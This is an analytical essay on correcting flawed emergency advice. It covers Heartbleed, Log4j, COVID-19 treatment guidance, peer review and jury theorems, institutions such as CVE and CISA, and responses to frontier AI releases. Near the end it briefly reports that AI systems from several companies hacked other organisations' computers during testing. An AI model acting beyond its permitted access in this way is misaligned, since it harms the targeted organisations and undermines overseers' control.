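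The four episodes give rough values for c and m. The lag, c, was under a day for Cloudflare's claim about stolen Heartbleed keys, four days for the withdrawn Log4j setting, and more than a month for the Mythos briefing's statistic on how fast attackers exploit flaws. The closest proxy for m is the share of citations of retracted COVID-19 studies that carried no warning, which was 86%. That probably overstates m for ordinary advice, because many of the citing papers were submitted before the retraction.

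### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people who hear of a mistake can avoid further harm from it. People who had been disinfecting their shopping could stop, and someone who had relied on the Log4j setting could install the patch the same day, unless an intruder had already got in. But a patient cannot undo a dose of a drug. Besançon and colleagues note that researchers early in the pandemic gave little consideration to the known heart risks of combining hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin. When a correction comes too late to help anyone, m is in effect 100%, and the best delay in the example is 8.3 days.

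Attackers also read advice about software. The model includes D from the first day, but a flaw that nobody is exploiting does little harm until somebody announces it. The first recorded attempt to exploit Heartbleed came less than a day after the announcement. An embargo on such a flaw helps defenders until a patch is ready. Once attackers have a working method, as they did with Log4Shell by 9 December 2021, withholding advice mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

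A wrong warning may also lead people to ignore the next one. If each wrong publication did ten units of harm in this way, the best delay when 2% of people miss the correction would rise from 0.9 days to 3. Nobody knows how large this harm is.

The fourth omission is a reason to publish sooner. The model assumes that private checking steadily finds errors, but in all four episodes outsiders found some errors only because the advice was public. If the publisher's own staff could never find the mistake, waiting would not reduce the 40% risk, and they should publish at once.

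But public checking has drawbacks. Besançon and colleagues, four scientists who look for errors in published papers, report that finding a flaw may take hours while a formal correction can take months. They are unpaid, have received legal and physical threats, and say the work brings no formal career benefit. Publishers who rely on strangers to check advice are therefore relying on people who have good reasons not to do it.

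### Speed in an emergency

Michael Ryan, head of the WHO's emergencies programme, gave a well-known defence of speed at a briefing on 13 March 2020. Asked what the world could learn from Ebola, he said, "If you need to be right before you move, you will never win." He added that "speed trumps perfection" and that the greatest error was to be paralysed by the fear of failure (Rev transcript, *World Health Organization COVID-19 Update March 13, 2020*, 2020).

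This argument is stronger in an epidemic than in the model. The model assumes that every day of delay does the same amount of harm, but infections multiply, so each lost day can do more harm than the one before.

Ryan was talking about action, however, and mostly about measures that health workers had used for decades. The World Economic Forum's summary of the briefing, *'Don't let this fire burn'* (2020), puts his slogan directly after the demand to interrupt chains of transmission, which meant finding infected people, isolating them and tracing their contacts. He was more careful about other measures. He said social distancing was costly and governments should use it for a limited time and a specific purpose. Asked about drugs, he described plans for scientists to run trials together using the same protocols.

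Six weeks later, the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in the journal *Science* that a crisis does not excuse weak research. According to *COVID-19 Treatments*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article (Simmons, 2020), they reasoned that urgency does not make it easier to tell whether a drug works, and that shortages of time, patients and money make it more important not to waste them on studies that cannot answer the question.

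They set five conditions for useful research, which *Back to WHAT?* lists:

- The study addresses an important gap in the evidence.
- Its design is rigorous.
- The researchers register their analysis in advance and keep to it.
- They report the results completely and promptly.
- The study can realistically recruit enough patients and finish while the answer is still useful.

Their example was hydroxychloroquine. By the time they wrote, researchers in North America had registered more than 18 trials of the drug for COVID-19, which were to enrol more than 75,000 patients. These trials competed for patients and left other treatments untested. Duplication also makes a false positive more likely. If 18 separate trials test a useless drug, and each has a one in 20 chance of a statistically significant result, there is a 60% chance that at least one will get one.

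London and Kimmelman recommended testing several treatments side by side in one large trial, and asked doctors not to give patients unproven drugs in ways that might interfere with trial recruitment. Premature advice can therefore slow the trials that would correct it. Besançon and colleagues suspect that the first hydroxychloroquine preprint may have slowed recruitment in France for the larger Discovery trial.

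One objection comes from the precautionary principle, which on some readings allows officials to act on weak evidence when the danger to health is considerable. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* cites an April 2020 argument that governments should encourage or require masks on this basis, and replies that uncertainty about a measure is a reason to study it while it is in use. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* suggests a way to do so. Officials often have to act without good evidence early in a crisis, but later they can introduce measures at different times in different places and compare the results.

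Ryan's advice is thus mostly compatible with London and Kimmelman's. An official can tell people to act today and admit that the evidence is weak, while researchers keep their usual standards for deciding what is true. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises*, a review of pandemic guidelines, found a similar division. The guidelines were intended to keep ethical standards unchanged but allowed faster procedures, such as online ethics committee meetings.

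The two positions do conflict over unproven treatments. A doctor who follows Ryan's slogan gives the drug now, while London and Kimmelman would have the doctor enrol the patient in a trial. Their position is stronger here, because a trial still lets some patients receive the drug and can show whether it helps.

### Should scientists publish first and review later?

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), the philosophers Heesen and Bright propose making early publication the normal practice in science, even without an emergency. Scientists would post papers online whenever they thought the papers were ready, then issue new versions in response to comments. Journals would review them afterwards and collect the best ones.

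One argument for publishing before review is that review takes a great deal of time and has little proven benefit. A study of a leading medical journal found that its reviewers agreed on what to do with manuscripts barely more often than they would by chance, and other research found that reviewers detect almost no fraud. Publishing first would let other scientists build on a result sooner without shortening the time its authors spend on it.

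*Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2022) describes an older experiment in which researchers resubmitted 12 psychology articles to the journals that had already published them. Nine got past the first screening, and the journals rejected eight of these without noticing that they had published them, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

Heesen and Bright accept that their plan to end review before publication has an important weakness. Such review assures outsiders such as journalists and officials, who often cannot judge a paper themselves, that at least one fairly disinterested expert found it worth publishing. The two philosophers reply that people trust this assurance too much, and the Surgisphere papers are evidence for their view. They add that a journal's later approval, perhaps months or years after publication, would be a better guide.

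That second reply is much less useful for urgent guidance, because people will have acted long before the approval arrives. Heesen and Bright judge their proposal by how efficiently scientists produce knowledge, so they do not weigh the harm to a patient who takes an ineffective drug in the meantime. Their argument supports showing a finding to other scientists early more than it supports telling the public to act on it.

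Critics also doubt that the proposal would work within science. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) objects that Heesen and Bright ignore the cost of changing the system, how review before publication can reduce bias, and the burden of many more published papers. Times Higher Education's *Yes peer review sucks attention economy hellscapes would be worse* warns that authors would have to compete for attention to get any reviews. Evidence from the pandemic gives this some support, since most COVID-19 preprints on the two main servers received no comments there. Heesen and Bright suggest that editors could ask people to review newly published papers, which would guarantee each paper a few readers.

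Reviewers also need data to check. Besançon and colleagues argue that sharing preprints without sharing the data can be worse than adopting no open practices. Aczel et al. (2025) conclude in *The present and future of peer review* that a fair assessment of peer review would need better data than anyone has.

### Why many reviewers may add little

Publishing early usually brings more reviewers, and the Condorcet jury theorem (1785) is the mathematical argument for having many of them. When a group votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer, the majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely than not to be right and the members' errors are independent.

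Arvan and colleagues illustrate this with voters who are right only 51% of the time. The majority of 100 such voters is wrong about 38% of the time, and the vote is tied another 8% of the time. With 100,000 voters, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in ten billion. More realistically, if each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the majority of three reviewers is right 78% of the time and the majority of five is right 84% of the time.

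All of this depends on independence. Suppose each reviewer gives the advice a score. With independent errors, the variance of the average score (a measure of its random error) is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one reviewer's score and n is the number of reviewers. If every pair of reviewers has errors with correlation ρ, the variance is instead:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each reviewer's error has variance σ² and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error never falls below ρσ², however many reviewers join. If the correlation is 0.2, 250 reviewers provide about as much information as five independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among the 250 heads of security who reviewed the Mythos briefing over one weekend, but their errors were probably correlated because they had similar jobs and read the same document.

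Reviewers' errors can be correlated even when the reviewers don't influence each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors in a trial all see the same evidence. Adding jurors can make the group better at interpreting that evidence, but does not help if the evidence is misleading. Similarly, the agencies that repeated Apache's assurance about the first Log4j patch were all relying on the same misleading evidence.

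Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the jury theorem's two conditions, competence and independence, are in fundamental tension. In a software emergency, for example, reviewers become competent by reading the maintainers' notes, but everyone who reads the same notes can pick up the same mistake. Researchers have also derived theorems in which a small group does best, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

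Arvan and colleagues think the problem is manageable for academic papers, because scholars are trained to challenge each other's arguments. They also cite studies in which scientists predicted which experiments other teams would manage to repeat. Prediction markets, where participants can see what others think, did at least as well as private surveys. That is encouraging, but people passing on a warning in the first hours of a crisis usually lack the time to think and the money at stake that market participants had.

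#### When people copy each other

Influence can make matters worse through an information cascade, in which people reasonably follow those before them and stop adding their own information. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and, having heard the earlier guesses, announces which colour they think is more common.

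Suppose the first person draws two red marbles and one blue, and says "red". The second draws two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the two draws together contain at least as many red marbles as blue, and the second person also says "red". The third person, with two blue marbles, has even more reason to say "red". A hundred people could all reason sensibly and still agree because of one person's draw, even if most of them had drawn mostly blue.

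In laboratory experiments, groups fail to use all the information their members hold. Some participants ignore the others' choices and rely on the marbles they drew themselves, which helps the people after them. Strong contrary evidence should end a cascade of copying, but in one experiment it did not always do so.

A cascade is harder to start when people publish their tests along with their conclusions. When Tero Marttila reproduced the attack that defeated the Log4j setting, other users could examine the analysis. A repost of "this setting protects you" doesn't show whether anyone has tested the claim.

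#### When sharing results stops the search

Honest, informative results can also mislead a group that shares them too quickly. In the earlier paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test the new treatment, and the other two work with the old one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both tests come out slightly against it, which happens 16% of the time in this example.

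If the researchers share the results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been 56% and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, running each 10,000 times. Groups whose members each saw only two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than groups whose members saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. Among groups of six, a small gain in reliability sometimes required much more time.

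This benefit shrinks when the better treatment is clearly better or each researcher collects more data, so it isn't a general reason to keep people uninformed. In his 2025 review, Zollman says there is no single answer to whether more connections improve a group's beliefs. The simulations are most relevant when an early conclusion could stop people from looking further. Apache raised its rating of the second Log4j flaw only because some researchers had kept trying to run code through it.

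#### Finding an error is not a vote

The jury theorem describes judgements that groups settle by voting or averaging, such as whether a paper is good. But one person can demonstrate many errors in technical advice to everyone else. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of spotting such an error, three reviewers working separately find it 3% of the time and 250 find it 92% of the time. A large crowd is therefore most useful for finding such errors, and less useful for questions of priority, such as whether companies should patch faster or wait, which no single test can settle.

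A publisher can get some of this benefit before release by asking a few people with different backgrounds to test the draft separately and write down what they find before comparing notes. In the example where 20% miss the correction, if this halved τ from 3 days to 1.5, the best delay would fall from 4.2 days to 3.1 and the expected loss from 7.2 to 4.6.

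## Which permanent bodies came out of earlier shocks, and have they worked?

The permanent bodies that have worked best do the same job whether or not there is an emergency. The CVE programme numbers software flaws, CISA lists the ones attackers are using, and WHO revises its advice on drugs as trials report. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated past incidents and pushed at least one very large company to change, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025. Most American security bodies have depended on CISA for money, and around 1,000 workers have left that agency, as Starks (2026) reported in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*.

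### Emergency teams and information-sharing centres

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) began to spread from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*. Two researchers at DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the people at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop it. One of them, William Scherlis, then proposed a permanent team. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that the agreement to set it up at Carnegie Mellon University came on 14 November, twelve days after the worm appeared.

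The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) was meant to coordinate outside experts. DARPA (1988) reasoned in its founding announcement of 13 December that no single organisation could keep experts on every kind of computer, so solutions had to come from "an organized community response of experts". The team would keep a list of technical contacts, site managers and officials, and connect them quickly in an emergency.

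The CERT Coordination Center still works in much the same way. The federally funded center takes reports of flaws, contacts the affected software makers, agrees on a publication date with them and publishes a note. The best sign of its influence is that other countries copied it, and several hundred response teams now exist. One of them, Finland's NCSC-FI, took four days to pass a report of Heartbleed on to OpenSSL, so even a permanent team with the right contacts can add a delay.

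Each information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) does a similar job for one industry. The centres came out of a 1998 presidential directive on protecting banks, power grids and other essential services, not from a single shock. Members report attacks to their centre, often on condition that it hides their names, and its analysts alert the other members. Member fees pay for most centres. The one for American state and local governments relied on federal money from CISA until that funding stopped at the end of September 2025, when it began to charge its members.

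An ISAC has a list of its readers, so it can send them a correction directly. But its alerts are usually private, which keeps outsiders from spotting mistakes and makes it very hard to measure how well ISACs work.

### Paying for free software before it fails

Heartbleed drew attention to how little money OpenSSL had. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer, although a large share of the web depended on its code. Within three weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative with pledges of $3.9 million over three years from about a dozen technology companies.

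The Initiative's money was probably well spent on OpenSSL. It paid for two full-time developers, and in September 2014 the project also published a policy on how it rates flaws and whom it warns in advance, which would have addressed many of the complaints about Heartbleed.

The Core Infrastructure Initiative did not help Log4j, whose volunteers still included nobody with the right security experience in 2021. An initiative that funds the projects people already worry about will tend to miss the next project to have a serious flaw. The Open Source Security Foundation, which replaced the Initiative in August 2020, has a wider remit. Its member companies pay for training, automated checks that any project can use, and tools that let users confirm where software came from. A sister project, Alpha-Omega, makes grants to individual projects.

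All of this is meant to make emergencies rarer, not to advise people during them. Its effect is hard to show because a prevented flaw leaves no record.

### One number for every flaw

The CVE programme began in 1999 with 321 entries and now lists more than 300,000 (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*). It had published over 67,000 in 2026 by mid-September, and forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). That is about 260 a day, compared with 321 in the whole of the original list. AI-assisted searches for flaws are driving much of the increase.

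MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, operates the CVE Program, and CISA funds it. A board drawn from companies and government agencies sets policy. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a meeting at which 14 of the board's 24 members discussed how to handle duplicate reports and credit when AI finds a flaw, and what happens to reserved numbers that an organisation never uses. The minutes appeared 26 days later, with a note that an AI tool had written the first draft and a request to report inaccuracies.

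Giving each flaw a single number prevents confusion in an emergency. Heartbleed briefly had two numbers because two groups discovered it and each obtained one, and the Finnish group had to tell readers to ignore its own. A company could have thought it had two flaws to fix, or searched for one number and missed advice filed under the other.

A CVE number doesn't guarantee a correct description. The organisation that issues the number, often the maker of the faulty software, usually writes the record. The CVE Program has an online form for suggesting updates to records and another for reporting a number that is in use before its record has appeared.

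#### The funding scare of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal CVE contract would run out the next day. The website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new CVEs after 16 April (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database*, 2025). MITRE expected damage to national databases, security tools and incident response. CISA extended the contract that night (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025).

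CISA later denied there had been a funding problem and called it "a contract administration issue". The distinction hardly matters to users, since a late signature would have stopped new entries just as a lack of money would have. The contract was worth $57.8 million, with options up to March 2026, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*.

Others immediately began to build alternatives. Several CVE Board members launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to end the programme's dependence on one government (Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year*, 2025). In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which also uses CVE numbers. Luxembourg's response team started a separate system in which organisations issue numbers without a central authority. These projects reduce the risk of a single point of failure,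 but people will lose the main benefit of CVE if they stop using the same number for the same flaw.

The CVE programme's funding looks safer now. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract and that the programme appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a copy of a CSO Online report on longform.social.

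The legal position is less settled. In June, DiMolfetta (2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*) reported a plan to write CISA's role in the vulnerability programme into law through the 2027 defence bill. Officials replied that rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Their concern is reasonable, because a law written a few years ago would hardly have allowed for 260 entries a day.

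The remaining problem is the quality of the records. In September CISA published a plan to make them more accurate, but outside experts were sceptical. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports two of their objections: the plan did not deal with how records identify the affected software, and CISA had not released its baseline measurements. Without those measurements, nobody outside the agency will be able to tell whether the records have improved.

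### A list of flaws that attackers are using

CISA started its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. Each entry has a deadline, which is binding on civilian federal agencies and a recommendation for everyone else. CISA added Log4Shell on 10 December 2021, the day of Apache's announcement, with a deadline of 24 December.

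The catalogue is a better guide than severity scores to what to fix first. It omits most published flaws, so a small team can work through the entries for its own software. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix others. The catalogue probably does not explain the whole gap, since a flaw that attackers are using also gets more news coverage and more urgent messages from the software's maker.

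CISA waits for evidence of an attack before adding a flaw to the catalogue, so a flaw's absence is weak evidence of safety, especially in the first days. The catalogue would have been a poor guide to Heartbleed on the first morning, when operators needed to patch but nobody had yet recorded an attack.

### A board that investigated afterwards

MeriTalk reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board was set up in February 2022 and that CISA managed and funded it. Half of its members were senior officials and half came from private companies, according to CISA's *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary*. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

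The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews, of the Log4Shell vulnerability, of a hacking group called Lapsus$, and of a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read US officials' e-mail through Microsoft's service. The third had the clearest effect. The board judged the intrusion preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture, and Microsoft's chief executive then told all staff to put security before other priorities. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, calls this the board's biggest achievement. Greene led the team that drafted the order behind the board and later served on it, so he has an interest in its reputation. The instruction to staff also does not prove that Microsoft's products became safer.

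CISA's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) reports that Australia announced a similar board in November 2023, and that the US administration asked Congress in March 2023 to give its own board a basis in law. The US board still lacked one when the government changed.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees. The stated reason, in a memo quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), was "eliminating the misuse of resources". The department's cyber review board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never finished. A dismissed member told Axios, for *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. Katie Moussouris, a former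 member, expected any successors to start largely from scratch.

By September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members, although it had kept the order that created the board. Greene used the pause to list what he would change:

- The board could not force a company to cooperate. Greene would give it a limited power to do so, with outside approval.
- Members with ties to a company had to stand aside. CISA's *CSRB FAQs* (2024) reports that four of the 16 did so for the Microsoft review. Greene wants temporary voting members to fill such gaps.
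- Support staff had nothing to do between reviews. NTSB staff use such periods to check whether anyone has carried out earlier recommendations.
- Companies saw the board as part of CISA. During the Salt Typhoon response, some feared that CISA would pass what they told it to the board.

The last flaw is the most serious for emergency guidance, because an agency that wants victims to talk to it in the first days cannot also look like the investigator. Greene concludes that the board should never start a review while an incident is under way. Under that rule, the board can improve advice in the next emergency but not in the current one.

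Two bills from late 2026 would each create a successor. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Democratic proposal for a five-member board to investigate attacks by AI agents, with subpoena power and its own engineers and forensic experts. Members would serve five-year terms after Senate confirmation, which should make them harder to dismiss all at once. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

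### Drug advice revised as trials report

A living guideline is official advice that a panel keeps under continuous review and publishes in dated versions. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, began publishing quick recommendations on single questions in 2016, aiming to issue new advice within about 90 days of a new trial. In September 2020 it joined WHO and MAGIC, a Norwegian non-profit, in publishing a living guideline on COVID-19 drugs.

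Researchers watch for new trials and combine their results with the earlier ones. A panel of doctors, methods specialists and former patients, who have declared their interests, then weighs benefits against harms and agrees on a "strong" or "conditional" recommendation. The new version replaces the old one and lists what has changed, and the process then repeats.

Hydroxychloroquine shows how long this takes. British researchers announced on 5 June 2020 that the drug had not reduced deaths in their large trial, and posted the full results on 15 July. WHO's international trial posted similar results on 15 October. On 17 December the living guideline recommended strongly against the drug for COVID-19 patients, however ill they were. That was 63 days after the second trial's results, 155 days after the first trial's full results and more than six months after the announcement. WHO had already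 advised doctors to use the drug only in trials, so the guideline replaced advice to wait for evidence with advice against using the drug.

Two other drugs took four and 19 months:

| Drug | Trial result | Change in the WHO guideline | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Full British results, 15 July 2020 | Strong advice against it, 17 December 2020 | 5 months |
| Remdesivir | Benefit in patients not yet in hospital, 22 December 2021 | From advice against it to advice in favour for high-risk patients with milder illness, 22 April 2022 | 4 months |
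| Ivermectin | No benefit in a large Brazilian trial, 30 March 2022 | From "only in trials" to advice against it for milder illness, 10 November 2023 | 19 months |

The panel reversed its advice on remdesivir, which it had recommended against in November 2020. It had less reason to hurry on ivermectin, because doctors who followed its existing advice were already not prescribing the drug outside trials. But the ivermectin preprint based on Surgisphere's data had influenced Peru's treatment advice in May 2020, and WHO's living guideline did not cover the drug until March 2021, leaving Peruvian doctors without international advice in the meantime.

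The living guideline was much slower than a volunteer posting on Twitter, but much faster than the *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents*, which retracted its hydroxychloroquine paper in December 2024. Unlike either, it put the old advice, the new advice and the reasons for the change in one place. Nobody seems to have measured how many doctors who read one version went on to read the next.

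WHO now has less money for such work. The United States, for years its largest donor, left in January 2026, and WHO's members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than originally planned.

### Quick reviews of preprints

Most preprints drew no public comments, and rapid review services tried to fix this. PREreview, a project that helps scientists review preprints openly, launched a form for outbreak research in January 2020. Reviewers answered a few questions, such as whether the data were available, so that one person could assess a paper quickly.

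*Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, a journal that MIT Press and the University of California, Berkeley, started in mid-2020 with a charitable grant, was more selective. Student volunteers and a software tool sorted new preprints, and editors then invited specialists to review the most important or worrying ones. Each reviewer rated the evidence on a scale from "strong" to "misleading". In September 2020, a report claiming that scientists had made the virus in a laboratory spread widely online. Within weeks, the journal published several expert reviews rejecting the report's evidence. Two years later, the journal widened its scope to all infectious diseases.

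Neither service could cover more than a small fraction of the papers. By Fraser and colleagues' count, scientists posted about 100 COVID-19 preprints a day, so two reviewers for each would have meant 200 reviews a day. The editors' main task was therefore choosing which preprints to review, and by choosing controversial ones they could miss dull but useful papers, as the crowd had. Authors could also ignore a review and leave the preprint unchanged, and readers who went straight to the preprint could easily miss the review.

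### How the designs compare

Four features seem to matter most for correcting advice: a named owner for each document, paid staff between crises, access to the evidence, and a duty to publish corrections.

| Body | Named owner | Paid staff between crises | Access to evidence | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE programme | The organisation that issued the number | Yes | Mostly what the software maker supplies | Anyone can suggest a change |
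| CISA's exploited-flaw list | CISA | Yes | Reports of attacks, some of them private | CISA can amend or remove an entry |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | The board | Support staff only | Interviews, if companies agreed | One report for each incident |
| WHO living guideline | A named panel | Yes | All relevant trials | New dated version replaces the old |
| Rapid review services | Named reviewers | Few, on grants | The preprint and any shared data | Cannot change the preprint |

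Only the living guideline comes close to having all four. Its versions work like a duty to publish corrections, because both the panel and its readers expect the panel to change its mind. The Log4j advice had owners and a public record, but its maintainers were volunteers fixing the software and writing the advice in the same week.

Having someone responsible for a document matters most when others keep copies of it. After Apache raised its severity score for the second Log4j flaw, NIST's vulnerability database showed the old score for five more days. Each document had an owner, but nobody was responsible for keeping the two consistent.

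Paid staff are the easiest feature to lose. The CVE programme nearly stopped because of a single contract, and a memo removed every member of the review board, while DARPA's idea of a small office with a good list of contacts has lasted since 1988. Bodies with several funders should be safer, though the Core Infrastructure Initiative had many funders and lasted only six years under its original name.

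### Are volunteers faster and bolder?

Volunteers and outside researchers often give better advice than permanent bodies in the first days after a shock, and sometimes for much longer. WHO declared in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists published an appeal to health authorities to recognise that people could catch the virus from the air in badly ventilated rooms. Days later WHO accepted that it could not rule this out, but its main public page did not plainly describe airborne spread until 30 April 2021, 13 months after its first statement. Anyone who followed the appeal would have opened the windows much earlier, at almost no cost.

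Caution makes sense for a drug that can harm patients, but it was a poor reason to withhold advice on ventilation. WHO's experts wanted firm proof of airborne spread before changing their advice, although the proof was slow to obtain and the precaution was cheap. The living guideline did not cover this question, and there was no deadline for reviewing the original statement.

Still, critics remember this case because the outsiders were right. The scientists who read meaning into chance similarities between the virus's spike protein and HIV were also outsiders, and they withdrew their preprint after two days. Nobody has compared a fair sample of early advice from volunteers and from permanent bodies on the same questions, so their relative error rates are unknown.

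In software the two often divide the work. On 17 November 2026, CISA told organisations to patch a serious Java flaw that the security firm Calif had found and named Java4Shell. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, reports that a Calif researcher using AI found the flaw in an hour and wrote a working exploit in two more, for under $200. Calif published the technical explanation but held back exploits for particular products until people had time to upgrade. Other companies confirmed the finding. CISA's notice told organisations to look for Java inside products they had bought, and to start with machines exposed to the internet. The agency could not have written the explanation as fast as Calif, but many operators had needed and lacked its kind of advice on where to look in the first days of Log4Shell.

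## What would improve the response to a sudden frontier AI release?

The most helpful changes would probably be letting outside testers publish their results on the day a company announces a model and paying someone to keep the public advice accurate afterwards. An earlier warning helps the defenders who receive it, but it would have prevented few of the errors in the four episodes. The main dispute is over how much evidence to publish. It became urgent in late 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption and kept the details secret.

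### No patch for a capability

Operators could remove Heartbleed from a server by installing an update, but they can't remove an AI model's ability to find flaws that way. The model's maker can restrict who uses it, but this contains the ability only until a rival builds a similar model. OpenAI did so only weeks after Mythos Preview, and open-weight models usually trail by six to seven months.

Outsiders also find it harder to check a restricted model than a free program. Anyone could download Log4j in December 2021 and try the attack, which is how volunteers found the mistakes in Apache's advice. In April 2026 only organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use Mythos Preview, so AISLE had to test other models to argue about what made Mythos Preview special.

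A new model can affect several fields, one after another. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview as a tool for finding software flaws, and most of the advice that followed covered patches and network defences. In July, Anthropic researchers used the model to attack a proposed standard for digital signatures. By December, many security teams were asking how soon they had to replace their encryption, which is slower than patching and involves different suppliers.

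Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, calls the widening gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to check them "verification asymmetry". Taylor wrote *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems had each hacked other organisations' computers during testing. Taylor wants standard public tests whose results outsiders can interpret.

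### Who could act in the first week

The UK AI Security Institute has already done part of what is needed by testing Mythos Preview and stating the limits of its test. It could do the same in the first week after another release if the company gave it the model early enough.

Its American counterpart is weaker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, however, it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Reuters'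 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

The government also tests models in secret at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 put the agency's director in charge of deciding, with classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners" (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement (Latham & Watkins,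 *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). They finished it in August, but the White House had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The agency may therefore know more about a new model in its first week than anyone else outside the company, but the public cannot see the evidence.

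The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It gathers findings from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but does not direct companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists what the administration left unspecified at the launch, including which agency would run Gold Eagle and how it would protect its data. The second omission matters because a list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any attacker. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises overblown but saw some use in a shared ranking of what to patch first.

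Gold Eagle is the closest thing to the AI information-sharing centre that the government's AI Action Plan had recommended, modelled on those that banks and power companies use. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes the resemblance. CISA, which knows the operators of power grids and water systems best, takes part in Gold Eagle but is not on the White House task force on AI. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could have trouble working with those operators as a result.

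The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. But the AI Act gives a developer up to two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has crossed the size threshold for the strictest rules, so the notice could arrive after the first wave of advice. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers could argue over whether this exemption covers a release to a few chosen partners. The Office could still ask for the developer's safety documents in the first week, but its job is to enforce the law, so a hospital would have to get instructions elsewhere.

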